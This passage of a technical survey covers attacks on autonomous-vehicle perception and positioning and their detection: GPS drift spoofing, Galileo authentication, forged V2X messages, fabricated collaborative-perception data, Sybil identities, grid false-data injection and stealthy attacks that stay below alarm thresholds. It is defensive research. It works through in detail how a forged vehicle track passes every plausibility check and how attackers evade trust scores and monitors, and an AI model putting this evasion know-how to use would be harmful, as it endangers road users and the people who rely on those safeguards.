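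*Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, a 2025 follow-up by Xu, Deng and Zhang, extends the method to other robots and reports a detection rate of up to 99.5%. That figure combines false positions, hidden obstacles and wrong labels in simulated drives in sun, rain and light at night. In fog, neither the method nor the two other defences tested detected anything. The assumed attacker again overwrites the vehicle's internal messages. As before, the gradual drift was 0.2 m per frame for ten frames, and the peak score was 132.

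The follow-up also tests a real ground robot, but only with printed patches on or near stop signs, not with false positions. The method sometimes raised false alarms on motorways, because at high speed it could track fewer points between camera frames. Lowering the limit to detect slower drifts would presumably cause more false alarms.

The 99.5% figure is therefore good evidence that a camera can expose fast, crude falsification of a position in clear weather, but it doesn't show whether a camera can expose a drift that takes 8.5 seconds to cross 0.85 m.

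### What an authenticated signal proves

All these checks accept the satellite signal as it arrives and look for contradictions elsewhere, whereas signal authentication examines where the signal came from. Civilian GPS signals traditionally carry no proof of origin, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Shen and colleagues cite a simple spoofer that cost $223.

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) as an operational public service since July 2025. Each satellite broadcasts navigation data describing its orbit and clock, along with a short code calculated from those data using a secret key. It releases the key a little later. The receiver stores the data and code until the key arrives, verifies that the key belongs to Galileo, and recalculates the code to check that it matches. To forge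 navigation data, an attacker would need the key before its release. The receiver also needs a roughly correct clock of its own, or an attacker could use keys that are already public.

The authentication code protects the content of the message but not the signals' arrival times, which a receiver uses to calculate its position. A genuine signal that arrives 3.3 nanoseconds late makes the satellite seem 1 m farther away. An attacker can record genuine signals and rebroadcast them, which *Infrastructure-enabled GPS Spoofing Detection and Correction* (2022) lists among the common types of spoofing. The receiver accepts the rebroadcast signals because their data and codes are authentic.

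Simple rebroadcasting gives the attacker little control. If every signal has the same delay, the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna and sets its clock slightly late. To make a car's calculated position drift sideways, the attacker must delay each satellite's signal by a different amount and adjust the delays continuously. This is considerably harder than forging unprotected signals, and a receiver with a stable clock can check for the time error. It would detect a delay of one microsecond, equivalent to 300 m, but might not detect one that grows by a nanosecond at a time.

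Authentication also helps only if the receiver acts on it. Many receivers combine Galileo with other systems to get more satellites in view. A receiver that averages authenticated Galileo signals with forged GPS signals can still produce a false position.

### Checking direction, movement and place

Genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while signals from a single transmitter, including rebroadcast ones, all come from one direction, which is hard to disguise. A receiver with several antennas can estimate each signal's direction from the small differences in arrival between the antennas. In the FusionRipper scenario, every false signal would come from the car behind, close to the horizon. This test works equally well against a jump, a slow drift and a rebroadcast because it does not depend on the position that the signals produce.

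Checking the direction of incoming signals requires more hardware, and it is difficult between tall buildings because reflections make genuine signals arrive from unexpected directions. Shen and colleagues warn that more advanced spoofers can get around the test. Several transmitters in different places would imitate the spread of real satellites better than one, but the attacker would have to keep them synchronised around a moving car. Testing signal strength is cheaper but less effective, since the attacker can reduce the power to just above that of the genuine signals.

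Inertial sensors are immune to radio spoofing, and over a few seconds they are accurate enough to expose a jump. Over longer periods their errors accumulate. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, the position calculated from it is wrong by

½ × 0.01 × time²

After 8.5 seconds the inertial error is 0.36 m, so a drift of 0.85 m in that time might still be detectable. But an attacker who slows the drift to 0.04 m/s needs 21 seconds to cover the same distance, and by then the inertial error is about 2.2 m. Wheel speed does little to help detect the drift, because a car that slides gradually across its lane travels almost exactly as far as one that stays in the centre.

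Inertial data, SAVIOR's predictions and PhyScout's image points all measure movement from one moment to the next. The attacker can evade them by moving more slowly. A map or a lane marking gives a fixed reference, and patience does not help against that. Suppose a camera measures the car's distance from the lane markings, and the monitor applies the rule

alarm if |position in lane from fusion − position in lane from camera| > 0.3 m for one second

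At a drift of 0.1 m/s, the alarm comes after about four seconds, when the car still has 0.45 m of its lane left. At 0.01 m/s, the alarm takes about half a minute, but the car is then only 0.31 m from the centre. The margin can be this small because camera and fusion both measure the quantity that matters, the car's position in the lane.

Shen and colleagues recommend lane detection as a safeguard for this reason. It was common in ordinary cars in 2020, but Apollo used it only to calibrate the camera, and the open-source Autoware system did not use it at all. A check based on it needs exceptions for worn markings and deliberate lane changes. Printed patterns on the road can also fool lane detection, though an attacker would then have to falsify the camera image and the satellite signal in step. The check also cannot measure how far along the road the car is, so it would miss a drift that leads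 to a wrong exit.

LiDAR map matching covers both directions, but during a take-over the filter rejects the correct LiDAR position because it no longer agrees with the corrupted estimate. A separate monitor could compare the satellite and LiDAR positions before fusion and raise an alarm if they disagreed for several seconds. FusionRipper works best when LiDAR matching is uncertain, for example because of rain or an outdated map, which is also when the monitor would need a wider margin. At those times, the car could cap the weight given to the satellite position at a fixed value, or slow down until the matching improves.

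An alarm indicates that one of the car's position estimates is wrong, but not necessarily which one. Shen and colleagues point out that an attacker could still disable the car's navigation even if detection were perfect, and a car that responded by stopping might stop in the middle of a motorway. If the lane markings and the road ahead are clear, the car could instead ignore the satellite signal and follow its lane at reduced speed until LiDAR matching or a human driver can establish where it is.

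## Vehicles that report objects which are not there

Connected vehicles exchange radio messages, so a car can get information about traffic that its own sensors cannot detect. The simplest messages give the sender's position, speed and heading. In collaborative perception, vehicles also share sensor data, such as LiDAR points or the bounding boxes of detected objects. If a sender deliberately sends false data, the receiving car may brake for a vehicle that does not exist or pull out in front of a real one.

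A digital signature does not prevent false reports. It proves that an authorised vehicle sent the message and that nobody changed it on the way, but someone who controls an authorised vehicle can sign a false position as easily as a true one. An uncompromised car that follows a spoofed satellite signal also signs false positions.

### Plausibility checks on position messages

A receiver can compare each message with physical limits and with the sender's earlier messages. Common checks are:

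- **Range.** The claimed position must lie within radio range.
- **Appearance.** A new vehicle should first appear at a distance, not right beside the receiver.
- **Speed.** The distance between two claimed positions must fit the claimed speed.
- **Heading.** The claimed positions must follow the claimed heading.
- **Overlap.** Two vehicles cannot occupy the same ground.
- **Minimum movement.** A vehicle whose position hardly changes is suspicious.

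Van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018) published *VeReMi*, the first public dataset for comparing such checks. It contains message logs from 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, with five kinds of false position. They tested the range, appearance, speed and minimum movement checks. The appearance check never did better than the other three, and the table summarises their results.

| Reported position | Range | Speed | Minimum movement |
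|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed point | Good | Poor | Good |
| True position plus a fixed offset of about 290 m | Poor | Useless | Useless |
| Random points anywhere in the area | Good | Good | Useless |
| Random points near the vehicle | Poor | Good | Useless |
| True at first, then frozen | Poor | Good | Good in dense traffic |

The fixed offset is the only one of the five that produces a consistent false track. The false position moves exactly as the real car does, so its speed and distance travelled are correct. In dense traffic with 30% attackers, only 30% of the minimum movement check's alarms were right, no better than picking messages at random.

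Later datasets are larger and more realistic. *VeReMi Extension* followed in 2020 and has 19 attack types, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). VeReMi NextGen, from June 2026, has 15 attack types, sensor errors and vehicles that change their pseudonyms. But many tests still use crude attacks. For example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (2026) selects fixed, offset and random positions, random speeds and delayed messages. Only offset positions and delayed messages can leave the track consistent, so a high average detection rate over such a set could hide a low rate for consistent false tracks.

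### A false vehicle that passes every check

Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s and receives messages once a second, as in the 2018 simulations. An attacker reports a car 300 m ahead in the same lane, moving at 15 m/s. After 50 seconds the gap has closed to 50 m. The false car then brakes at 3 m/s² for four seconds, until its claimed speed is 3 m/s. If the real car did not react, it would by then be only 6 m behind the false one and closing at 17 m/s, so it has to brake hard.

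The limits for range, appearance, speed and movement in this table are all among those that van der Heijden and colleagues tested.

| Check | Limit | False car | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | At most 400 m away | 300 m or less | Pass |
| Appearance | First message from at least 200 m away | 300 m | Pass |
| Speed | Claimed and calculated speed differ by at most 2.5 m/s | At most 1.5 m/s | Pass |
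| Heading | Along the direction of movement | Along the lane | Pass |
| Overlap | No other vehicle in the same place | Empty stretch of lane | Pass |
| Minimum movement | At least 1 m between messages | At least 3 m | Pass |

The difference of 1.5 m/s arises because the receiver calculates an average speed over the last second, while the message gives the speed at the end of it:

difference = braking rate × time between messages / 2

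An honest driver who brakes at more than 5 m/s² would exceed the strictest limit tested, 2.5 m/s. This helps explain why the speed check raised false alarms when vehicles braked for traffic lights. More frequent messages would allow a tighter limit, but the attacker's calculated track would stay within that limit too.

On a straight, open road, the receiving car's own LiDAR would show that the lane is empty. The attack therefore works best where a lorry or a bend hides the false car's position, which is also where an honest message is most useful.

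### Adding and removing objects in a shared view

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, studied attacks on vehicles that share sensor data. The attacker controls one vehicle and changes only the data that vehicle sends. This data can be raw LiDAR points, feature maps (the intermediate output of a neural network) or bounding boxes.

To add a car to shared LiDAR points, the attacker calculates where the lasers would have hit it and sends those points. To remove a car, the attacker replaces the points on its surface with others that the detector does not recognise as a vehicle. If the vehicles share feature maps instead, the attacker changes the values around the chosen location. If they share boxes, the attacker adds or deletes one.

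Checks on a single scan offer little protection, because attackers can calculate points that follow the geometry of real lasers. CARLO, which checks for beams passing through supposedly solid objects, detected 77.7% of the added cars at first. When the attackers let no beam pass through the added cars, CARLO did little better than guessing, and the attack still worked more than 70% of the time.

The researchers' own defence, Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), compares free and occupied space across vehicles:

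1. Each vehicle uses its LiDAR to draw a map of the road around it, marking every area as free, occupied or unknown. Ground that the lasers reach without hitting an object is free.
2. The vehicles exchange maps and adjust them for movement since each scan.
3. An area that is free on one map and occupied on another raises an alarm. The software then merges the maps and treats disputed areas as unknown, except that each receiver keeps its own observations.
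4. The software compares the merged map with the final list of detected objects. A box over free ground suggests an added object, and an occupied area without a box suggests a removed one.

Small conflicts do not count, because no two maps match perfectly. The table shows results from simulated scenes with three to five connected vehicles, in which the target was within 30 m of the victim.

| Shared data | Attacker's aim | Attack success | Attacks detected | False alarm rate |
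|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR points | Add an object | 86.0% | 83.8% | 2.0% |
| LiDAR points | Remove an object | 87.3% | 81.2% | 5.6% |
| Feature maps | Add an object | 90.0% | 83.4% | 2.0% |
| Feature maps | Remove an object | 99.3% | 83.6% | 2.2% |
| Boxes | Add an object | 98.7% | 80.8% | 2.7% |
| Boxes | Remove an object | 0.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

The paper's summary gives a detection rate of 91.5%, higher than the table shows for any attack, at a false alarm rate of 3%. The attackers in these tests also altered their own maps to match their false reports, but this did not hide the attack because an honest vehicle's map still showed the true state of the road.

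When vehicles share bounding boxes, the receiver combines their lists and keeps every object that at least one vehicle reports. A dishonest vehicle therefore cannot remove an object that an honest vehicle reports, but it can add a false one by reporting it.

The researchers also recorded data from three real cars on a test track in Michigan and applied the attacks to the recordings. In one scene, a false vehicle appeared in 76% of frames and made Baidu's Apollo software stop during a right turn. In another, removing an approaching car led Apollo to report a collision as it pulled out of a parking space.

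### Small shifts of real objects

Comparing free space works less well when the attacker moves a real object slightly. Zhang and colleagues, who include two of CAD's developers, tested CAD in 2026 in a setup where it ignored conflicts smaller than about 2.7 m². If a car 4.5 m long shifts 0.5 m sideways, its box covers only 2.25 m² of free ground, which is below that limit. CAD detected 4.6% of shifts below 0.5 m. Shifts this small, repeated over a few frames, made a simulated car brake on a clear road.

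Their new defence, PoseGuard, compares the vehicles' feature maps only around each important object, because a false shift changes too little of the whole map to show clearly in an overall comparison. At a false alarm rate of 5%, PoseGuard detected 96–99% of the strongest single-frame attacks in simulation and 80.5% on real recordings. When the attacker spread small shifts over several frames, the detection rates fell to 58–84% in simulation and 49–53% on real recordings.

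PoseGuard mainly detects unusually strong features. The attacker's false features are this strong because the attacker amplifies them to outweigh those from honest vehicles. Without amplification, the attack still moved the object to roughly the intended place in 42% to 68% of cases, and PoseGuard detected only 9% to 15% of these attacks. An attacker who accepts a lower success rate can therefore usually avoid detection.

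### Trust scores

Another approach is to give each vehicle a trust score based on its past reports. Hallyburton and Pajic (2025), in *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE*, keep one score for every vehicle and another for every reported object:

trust = positive evidence / (positive evidence + negative evidence)

An object gains trust when trusted vehicles report it and loses trust when vehicles that should be able to see it do not report it. A vehicle gains trust by reporting trusted objects, and loses it by reporting distrusted ones or by missing objects it should have seen. The system uses a Kalman filter to combine position measurements, and distrusted vehicles have less influence on the result.

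Hallyburton and Pajic tested MATE at simulated road junctions with four observers. With one observer compromised, it removed 94% of the error the attack added. With two compromised, it still removed 76%, but their false objects moved at random. Hallyburton and Pajic acknowledge that attackers who coordinate to report the same false object would be harder to identify.

A single lie can also disappear among many truthful reports. Suppose an attacker reports 20 real objects and one false one in each of ten frames. If both kinds of evidence start at 1 and every report counts equally, the attacker's trust is

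(1 + 200) / (2 + 210) = 0.95

Watching for longer does not help, because the truthful reports accumulate too. SABER, the system presented in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), therefore keeps a separate score for each pair of vehicle and suspicious object. In the example, the score for the false object would be 1 / (2 + 10), or 0.08. The lowest of a vehicle's scores limits its overall trust.

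SABER also ignores the sender's own reports when it judges whether an object exists. Otherwise an attacker could make a false object more credible by reporting it repeatedly. When the researchers let SABER use the sender's reports, without changing the alarm limit, detection of added objects fell from 100% to zero.

The table compares the two systems after ten frames of attack on one object, with vehicles sharing boxes.

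| Attack | System | Attackers flagged | Honest vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one object | MATE | 97.2% | 14.5% |
| Remove one object | SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% |
| Add one object | MATE | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| Add one object | SABER | 100% | 5.6% |

MATE flagged attackers who added an object about as often as it flagged honest vehicles. SABER needs time to detect an attack and may miss those that last only one or two frames or keep switching between objects. Qingzhao Zhang co-wrote the papers on CAD, PoseGuard and SABER, and all three rely heavily on the same simulated dataset, so tests by an unrelated team would be valuable.

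Trust scores also give an attacker a new target. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the team that built SABER, describes an attacker who sends no messages but places an object by the road that LiDAR detectors recognise from some directions and miss from others. One honest car then fails to report something that the others can see. The defence flagged that car or reduced its influence in up to 87.76% of scenarios, depending on the defence used. The paper proposes leaving areas where a vehicle's own perception is uncertain out of the trust calculation, which cut the attack's success rate by 35% to 100%.

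### A reference that trusts no vehicle

CAD and PoseGuard rely on the receiving car's own observations, but an attacker may also have spoofed its LiDAR. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, use the previous frame as the reference instead. Their system, PRBI, divides the vehicles into two groups in each frame, combines the data within each group and compares the result with the last frame it accepted:

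similarity = objects found in both frames / all different objects in the two frames

A group that includes an attacker should score low. With k attackers, a random group contains none of them about once in 2^k tries, so the share of groups that pass indicates how many attackers there are. The method can handle any number of attackers as long as one vehicle is honest. It restored detection precision to between 79.4% and 86.9% of its pre-attack level.

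The attacks PRBI was tested against changed much of the scene. Similarity was about 0.8 in normal traffic and rarely above 0.3 under attack. If an attacker adds one false car to a scene with 20 real objects, the similarity is 20/21, or about 0.95, and the group probably passes. PRBI also assumes that the first frame is correct, so a false object that is present from the start becomes part of the reference.

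The defences make different assumptions about who is honest:

| Method | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Checks on position messages | Nothing about other vehicles, but the lie has to break a rule |
| CAD | An honest vehicle sees the disputed area, and the receiver's own map is correct |
| PoseGuard | The receiver detects the object correctly with its own sensors |
| MATE | Honest observers carry more weight than attackers, and the computer that combines the data is honest |
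| SABER | One attacker, several honest observers of the object, and an honest computer combining the data |
| PRBI | At least one honest vehicle, and a correct first frame |

### One honest observer, none, or too few

Other vehicles can sometimes expose a false report. The false car from the earlier example, now hidden from the receiver by a lorry, shows when they can. The calculations use a simplified version of MATE in which an object starts with one unit each of positive and negative evidence, and each vehicle adds its trust score, here 0.8, in every frame.

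When only one honest vehicle sees the area, the attacker reports a car there and the honest vehicle reports free road. After ten frames, each side has contributed 8 units of evidence, so the false car's trust is 9/18, or 0.5, and it stays there for as long as the two disagree. CAD raises an alarm because the maps conflict, but it cannot identify which vehicle is lying. SABER has the same limitation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, because it judges each vehicle by the other's reports. The receiver can still slow down until it sees the road itself. If the receiver is the honest observer, it can rely on its own sensors.

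**No honest vehicle sees the area.** Every honest map marks it as unknown, so nothing contradicts the false report. Zhang and colleagues consider this rare at dangerous distances, because honest maps in their scenes covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. But those scenes contained three to five connected vehicles, and the maps would leave larger gaps on a road with only one or two. A car at 20 m/s also covers 30 m in 1.5 seconds, so it has to react to objects much farther away than that.

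An attacker can also hide a real car by not reporting it. The receiver is then no worse informed than if it had received no message, unless it treats a missing report as proof that the road is clear. The receiver should therefore treat any area it cannot see as unknown until a trusted source reports it clear.

**Colluding identities outnumber the honest vehicle.** Suppose three identities report the false car and one honest vehicle reports free road. After ten frames, the false car's trust is

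(1 + 24) / (2 + 24 + 8) = 0.74

The system now rates the false car as probably real, so it lowers its trust in the honest vehicle for failing to report it. The honest vehicle's conflicting reports then carry less weight, which makes the false car still more credible. CAD still raises an alarm if the receiver treats one conflicting map as enough, but the attackers would win a majority vote.

The three identities may belong to one vehicle, which is called a Sybil attack. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) points out that all the messages in such an attack come from the same radio, however many vehicles they describe. The signal can therefore be independent evidence about the sender. Tracks that are too similar are another clue, but colluding vehicles can confirm each other's false positions. *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) has roadside units verify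 and sign each vehicle's track instead, which requires the roadside units to be honest. If one attacker controlled three separate cars, checking for a shared radio or similar tracks would not reveal it.

Giving new identities little trust also helps. A roadside sensor with a full trust weight of 1 outweighs three identities only if each weighs less than a third. But attackers can build up trust by sending accurate reports first. The insiders in *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions* (2026) also give each other the highest rating and honest vehicles the lowest. Its strongest attacker knows the limit below which the system excludes a vehicle and stays just above it. A roadside sensor that observes the disputed stretch of road could still expose the false car if the receiver gives its measurement priority instead of counting it as one vote among four.

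## Limits on any detector, and ways to limit undetected harm

Like a car with several sensors or a group of vehicles that share data, a power grid has to determine which readings to accept. Its central system does this partly by checking whether the readings are consistent with each other. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), the full version of a 2009 conference paper, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed that an attacker can change the system's estimate by any amount without making the readings less consistent.

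### An error that leaves the residual unchanged

In the simplified grid model that Liu and colleagues used, the meter readings are

z = Hx + e

where x is the true state of the grid, H is a matrix describing how each reading depends on the state, and e is the random error. The control centre calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings. It raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large.

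An attacker who wants to change the estimate by c adds the error a = Hc to the readings. This is exactly how the readings would have changed if the state had really moved by c. The estimate then becomes x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The attack leaves the residual as it was, so the alarm threshold makes no difference.

Three sensors that measure the same position give a small example. The system averages their readings, and the attacker adds an error of 3 m to one, two or all of them:

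| Errors added | Error in the average | Change in the residuals | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, −1, −1) | Alarm, and the false sensor looks wrong |
| (3, 3, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, −2) | Alarm, but the honest sensor looks wrong |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3 | (0, 0, 0) | No alarm |

A traditional remedy is to discard the reading with the largest residual and test again. With two false sensors, this removes the correct one. The remaining two agree perfectly, so the alarm stops and the error rises from 2 m to 3 m. Power engineers knew that related errors could make a good meter look bad, and they developed better ways to identify the bad ones. But as Liu and colleagues point out, those methods still use the size of the residual to detect that anything is wrong.

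When several sensors measure the same quantity, a single correct reading is enough to cause a conflict with false ones, but more than half the readings must be correct to show which are false. Three sensors are therefore enough to identify one false reading, and five are enough to identify two. This holds only if the attacker has to compromise each sensor separately, so five cameras that the same printed pattern can fool count as one.

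The total number of sensors matters less than the number that measure the quantity under attack. One test grid had 1,122 meters, but in most cases an attacker needed to control only ten to give one part of the state a chosen false value. The frustum attack of Hallyburton and colleagues likewise works because only the LiDAR directly measures the distance that the attacker falsifies.

Liu and colleagues stress that their attack is hard to carry out. The attacker has to know the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and which normally only the control centre has. The attacker also has to tamper with meters in protected places. The simplified model is less accurate for large grids, and experienced operators might notice something odd. A car's sensor layout is easier to learn, because it is fixed and the attacker can buy the same model of car.

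### A limit for every detector

A cleverer test might detect what the residual misses. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, use a standard statistical result that limits every possible test. It compares the data a monitor receives in normal operation with the data it receives under attack. The total variation distance between them is

TV = ½ × sum over all possible data of |probability under attack − normal probability|

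The distance is 0 if both situations produce the same data equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same data. It is also the largest difference between the two probabilities of any single event. An alarm is an event, so

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV

With a false alarm rate of 1% and a distance of 0.05, no monitor can detect more than 6% of attacks. The limit applies to handwritten rules, neural networks and language models, and to any combination of them that uses the same data.

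For example, suppose a sensor measures a distance whose true value the monitor knows. The readings have a typical random error of 0.5 m, and an attacker adds a constant 6 cm. With a false alarm rate of 1%, normally distributed errors give these results:

| Independent readings | TV | Upper limit on detection | Best possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 6% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.45 | 46% | 13% |
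| 1,000 | 0.94 | 95% | 93% |

Even the best test can fall well short of the limit. The distance also depends on how much data the monitor has, so a small constant error becomes detectable over time. More data helps here because the monitor knows the true value. If it has to estimate that value from the same false readings, as with a satellite position that drifts slowly, more readings may help very little.

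Processing data cannot increase the distance, so the limit for a symbolic monitor that receives only the perception report is never higher than the limit for a monitor with the raw sensor data, and is often lower. In one of the frustum attacks, the LiDAR data still contained the points from the real car, but the report gave only the false position. Independent evidence can raise the limit because it adds data that the attacker did not choose.

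A weak result for one detector does not prove that an attack is undetectable. PoseGuard, the defence for vehicles that share sensor data, was set to a 5% false alarm rate and detected 9% to 15% of the attacks that avoided unusually strong features. The distance is therefore at least 0.04 to 0.10, but it could be much larger, and a different detector might find those attacks easily.

### Attacks that pass any detector

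Khazraei and colleagues then ask when an attacker can cause serious harm while keeping the distance close to zero. They study vehicles and machines whose controllers use camera images and data from other sensors.

Their attack starts with a tiny false offset and lets it grow as a real deviation would grow if nobody corrected it. At each moment, the attacker replaces the sensor data with the data the vehicle would produce if it were displaced by that offset. The result is

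true position = position shown in the data + false offset

The controller keeps the position shown in the data near the centre of the lane, so the real car moves away from the centre as the offset grows. The data look normal because they describe a car that the controller is steering successfully.

This works only if the controlled system, which engineers call the plant, is unstable without correction. A balanced pole falls over, and a car whose heading is slightly wrong leaves its lane. If small deviations died out by themselves, the false offset would die out too.

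The controller must also be stable, meaning it brings the system back after a disturbance. A better controller can make the attack harder to detect, because it quickly removes the slight irregularity that the start of the attack leaves in the data. The faster the plant diverges without correction, the less time the attacker needs.

The attacker has to know how the vehicle moves but does not need to know the perception network or the sensors' noise. Knowing the motion is enough if it follows linear equations. If the motion is nonlinear, the attacker also benefits from a good running estimate of the vehicle's true state, because without one, causing more harm makes the attack easier to detect.

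Finally, the attacker has to falsify every sensor that would reveal the offset. If the attacker replaces only the camera image, the monitor can still detect the attack when the image contradicts a heading measurement the attacker has not altered.

The researchers simulated two cases. The first was an inverted pendulum, a rod that must be kept upright, with a camera measuring its angle and a separate sensor measuring its rotation speed. The attack tipped the rod into the unsafe region. When the attacker's estimate of the rod's state was good, the residual looked the same as in normal operation, and it grew as the estimate got worse.

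The second case was a car keeping its lane at 25 m/s. The attacker shifted the camera image and falsified the heading, starting with offsets of 1 mm and 0.001 radians. At that speed, the false heading moves the car sideways by 25 × 0.001 = 0.025 m/s, so a car with 0.85 m free on each side would reach the edge of its lane after about 34 seconds. The monitor used two tests, one for large residuals and one for their running total, each with a false alarm rate of 5%. Over 1,000 simulations, neither test raised alarms more often during the attack than before it.

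These simulations support the theory less directly than they seem to. For the pendulum, the main theorem requires a sum to stay below 0.057, but the paper's values make one part of it already 0.33 × 0.2 = 0.066. For the car, the paper gives 0.0106 for a quantity that must stay below 0.032, but the values it lists produce about 0.032. A weaker version of the theorem requires less of the controller but allows attacks to be more detectable. The simulations are good evidence that the attack evades two common tests, but the claim about every possible test depends on the proofs and their conditions.

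### When the theorem does not apply

The attacker in the theorem is stronger than most considered so far. Khazraei and colleagues say physical spoofing may not be able to produce the false images, so they assume the attacker has digital access, for example through altered camera software. Someone with a sticker, an umbrella or a projector cannot normally replace the camera's whole view with a consistent one from another position.

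A single uncompromised sensor can also defeat the attack if it measures the growing offset, as a lane camera does when the attacker controls only the satellite signal.

A phantom pedestrian or a misread sign causes harm without any slowly growing deviation, so the theorem does not apply to it, but the total variation limit still does.

The theorem's conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, so a vehicle that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable to some other undetectable attack. Khazraei and colleagues say a plant that is stable without control can be secure, but they leave the formal analysis to later work.

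### The price of a stricter monitor

Engineers can lower a monitor's threshold so that smaller errors raise an alarm, but normal errors then raise more alarms as well. A false alarm rate of 5%, PercepGuard's rate on ordinary videos, sounds low. If a car follows 20 new tracks a minute and the monitor judges each one once, it produces

20 × 0.05 = 1 false alarm per minute

To have only one false alarm in 100 hours of driving, the monitor could wrongly flag just one track in 120,000.

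Combining two checks changes both rates. Suppose each check detects 90% of attacks, has a false alarm rate of 5%, and makes its mistakes independently of the other:

| Rule | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 90% | 5% | 1 minute |
| Alarm if either check fails | 99% | 9.75% | About 30 seconds |
| Alarm only if both fail | 81% | 0.25% | 20 minutes |

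In practice, two checks rarely make independent mistakes. Rain can disturb a camera and a LiDAR at the same time, so that both checks raise false alarms together, and an attacker may design one pattern to pass both.

The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse. The share of alarms that are real is

real alarms / (real alarms + false alarms)

Suppose an attacker falsifies one track in a million. At 20 tracks a minute, that is about one attack every 833 hours of driving. A monitor that detects 95% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate produces 0.95 real alarms and about 50,000 false ones per million tracks, so about one alarm in 53,000 is real. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% improves this to about one in 1,050.

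*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) recommends giving the expected time between false alarms instead of a percentage. An operator can easily judge whether one false alarm an hour is tolerable, but a percentage means little to an operator who doesn't know how often the monitor makes a decision and how common attacks are.

An alarm can be useful even if no attack caused it. Detectors make accidental errors far more often than anyone attacks them, and a car should respond to a badly wrong position whatever the cause. But most alarms will be false or harmless, so the usual response has to be mild.

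### Alarms that serve the attacker

If a car always makes an emergency stop when its sensors disagree, an attacker can stop it with even a crude false report that makes the camera and LiDAR contradict each other. A stricter monitor makes this easier, because a smaller disturbance will raise an alarm.

The danger depends on how hard the car brakes. Suppose it is driving at 25 m/s with another car 25 m behind, whose driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If both cars brake at 8 m/s², close to the maximum on a dry road, the driver behind would need a gap of at least

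25 × 1.5 = 37.5 m

and so hits the car in front. If the first car slows at only 2 m/s² and the driver behind responds at 3 m/s², the gap never falls below about 18 m.

When a sensor's reading is in doubt, as when a parked car seems to drift, the car can slow gently and brake hard only if a sensor it still trusts shows an obstacle close ahead. An attacker gains less from causing gentle slowing than from causing hard braking. However, the car also takes longer to stop for a real obstacle that only the disputed sensor has detected, so the right balance depends on the car's speed, the distance to the obstacle and the traffic behind.

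Urbina and colleagues propose measuring the harm done by unnecessary automatic responses in industrial plants instead of counting false alarms. In earlier work, some of the same researchers tested whether a response triggered by a false alarm could ever make the plant unsafe. Developers could run the same test on a car's emergency stop, with traffic behind the car.

### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

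An adaptive attacker who always stays below the threshold never triggers an alarm, as in the last tests of SAVIOR, so detection rates cannot show which monitor limits such an attacker better. To compare monitors, Urbina and colleagues instead plot the largest error the attacker can cause per unit of time against the expected time between false alarms.

Researchers first attacked a room-sized water treatment plant with ordinary false readings and commands. A monitor that kept a running total of the residuals detected all of these attacks. The researchers then assumed an attacker who knew the plant model, the detection test and its threshold, and who chose each false reading to do as much damage as possible without triggering an alarm.

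This showed a large difference between two common kinds of test. If a monitor judges each reading alone, the attacker can make every reading wrong by the full threshold. With a running total like SAVIOR's, the attacker can use up the threshold only once and then has only the small allowance for normal errors. With a threshold of 1 for single readings, and a running total with an allowance of 0.3 and a limit of 2, the errors that 100 readings can contain add up to

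single readings: 100 × 1 = 100

running total: 2 + 100 × 0.3 = 32

In the plant, the attacker tried to make a water tank overflow by reporting too low a level. The inlet closed when the reported level reached 0.8 m, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 m, so the attacker needed an undetected error of 0.3 m. The test on single readings allowed an overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. The running total could prevent an overflow with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms. That average comes from eight hours of normal operation, which would contain only about three false alarms.

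A more accurate model of the plant also limited the damage. When the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage filters and pipes, the attack took over five minutes with the most detailed of three models and less than three minutes with the other two. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against all three models.

Modelling two closely related signals together can also limit the damage. In data from a large working water facility in the United States, this left the attacker less room to cause undetected harm than modelling each signal separately, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

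Developers could apply the same measure to a car by choosing an error that matters, such as how far the car moves sideways in its lane.

An attacker who never raises an alarm may still be conspicuous, because at a false alarm rate of 5%, 100 independent checks in a row would pass without an alarm only 0.6% of the time. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, therefore also study hidden attacks, which trigger alarms exactly as often as normal noise does. These can do more harm. A simple threshold test records only that a reading was too high, not by how much, so the attacker can insert an error of any size in the 5% of readings that may raise an alarm. Recording the size of each excess would reveal these errors.

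Hashemi and colleagues also warn that fixed rules, such as a maximum pressure for a vessel, offer little or no protection against such attackers, who can report a normal value. The same is true of a symbolic rule that limits a pedestrian's height or speed.

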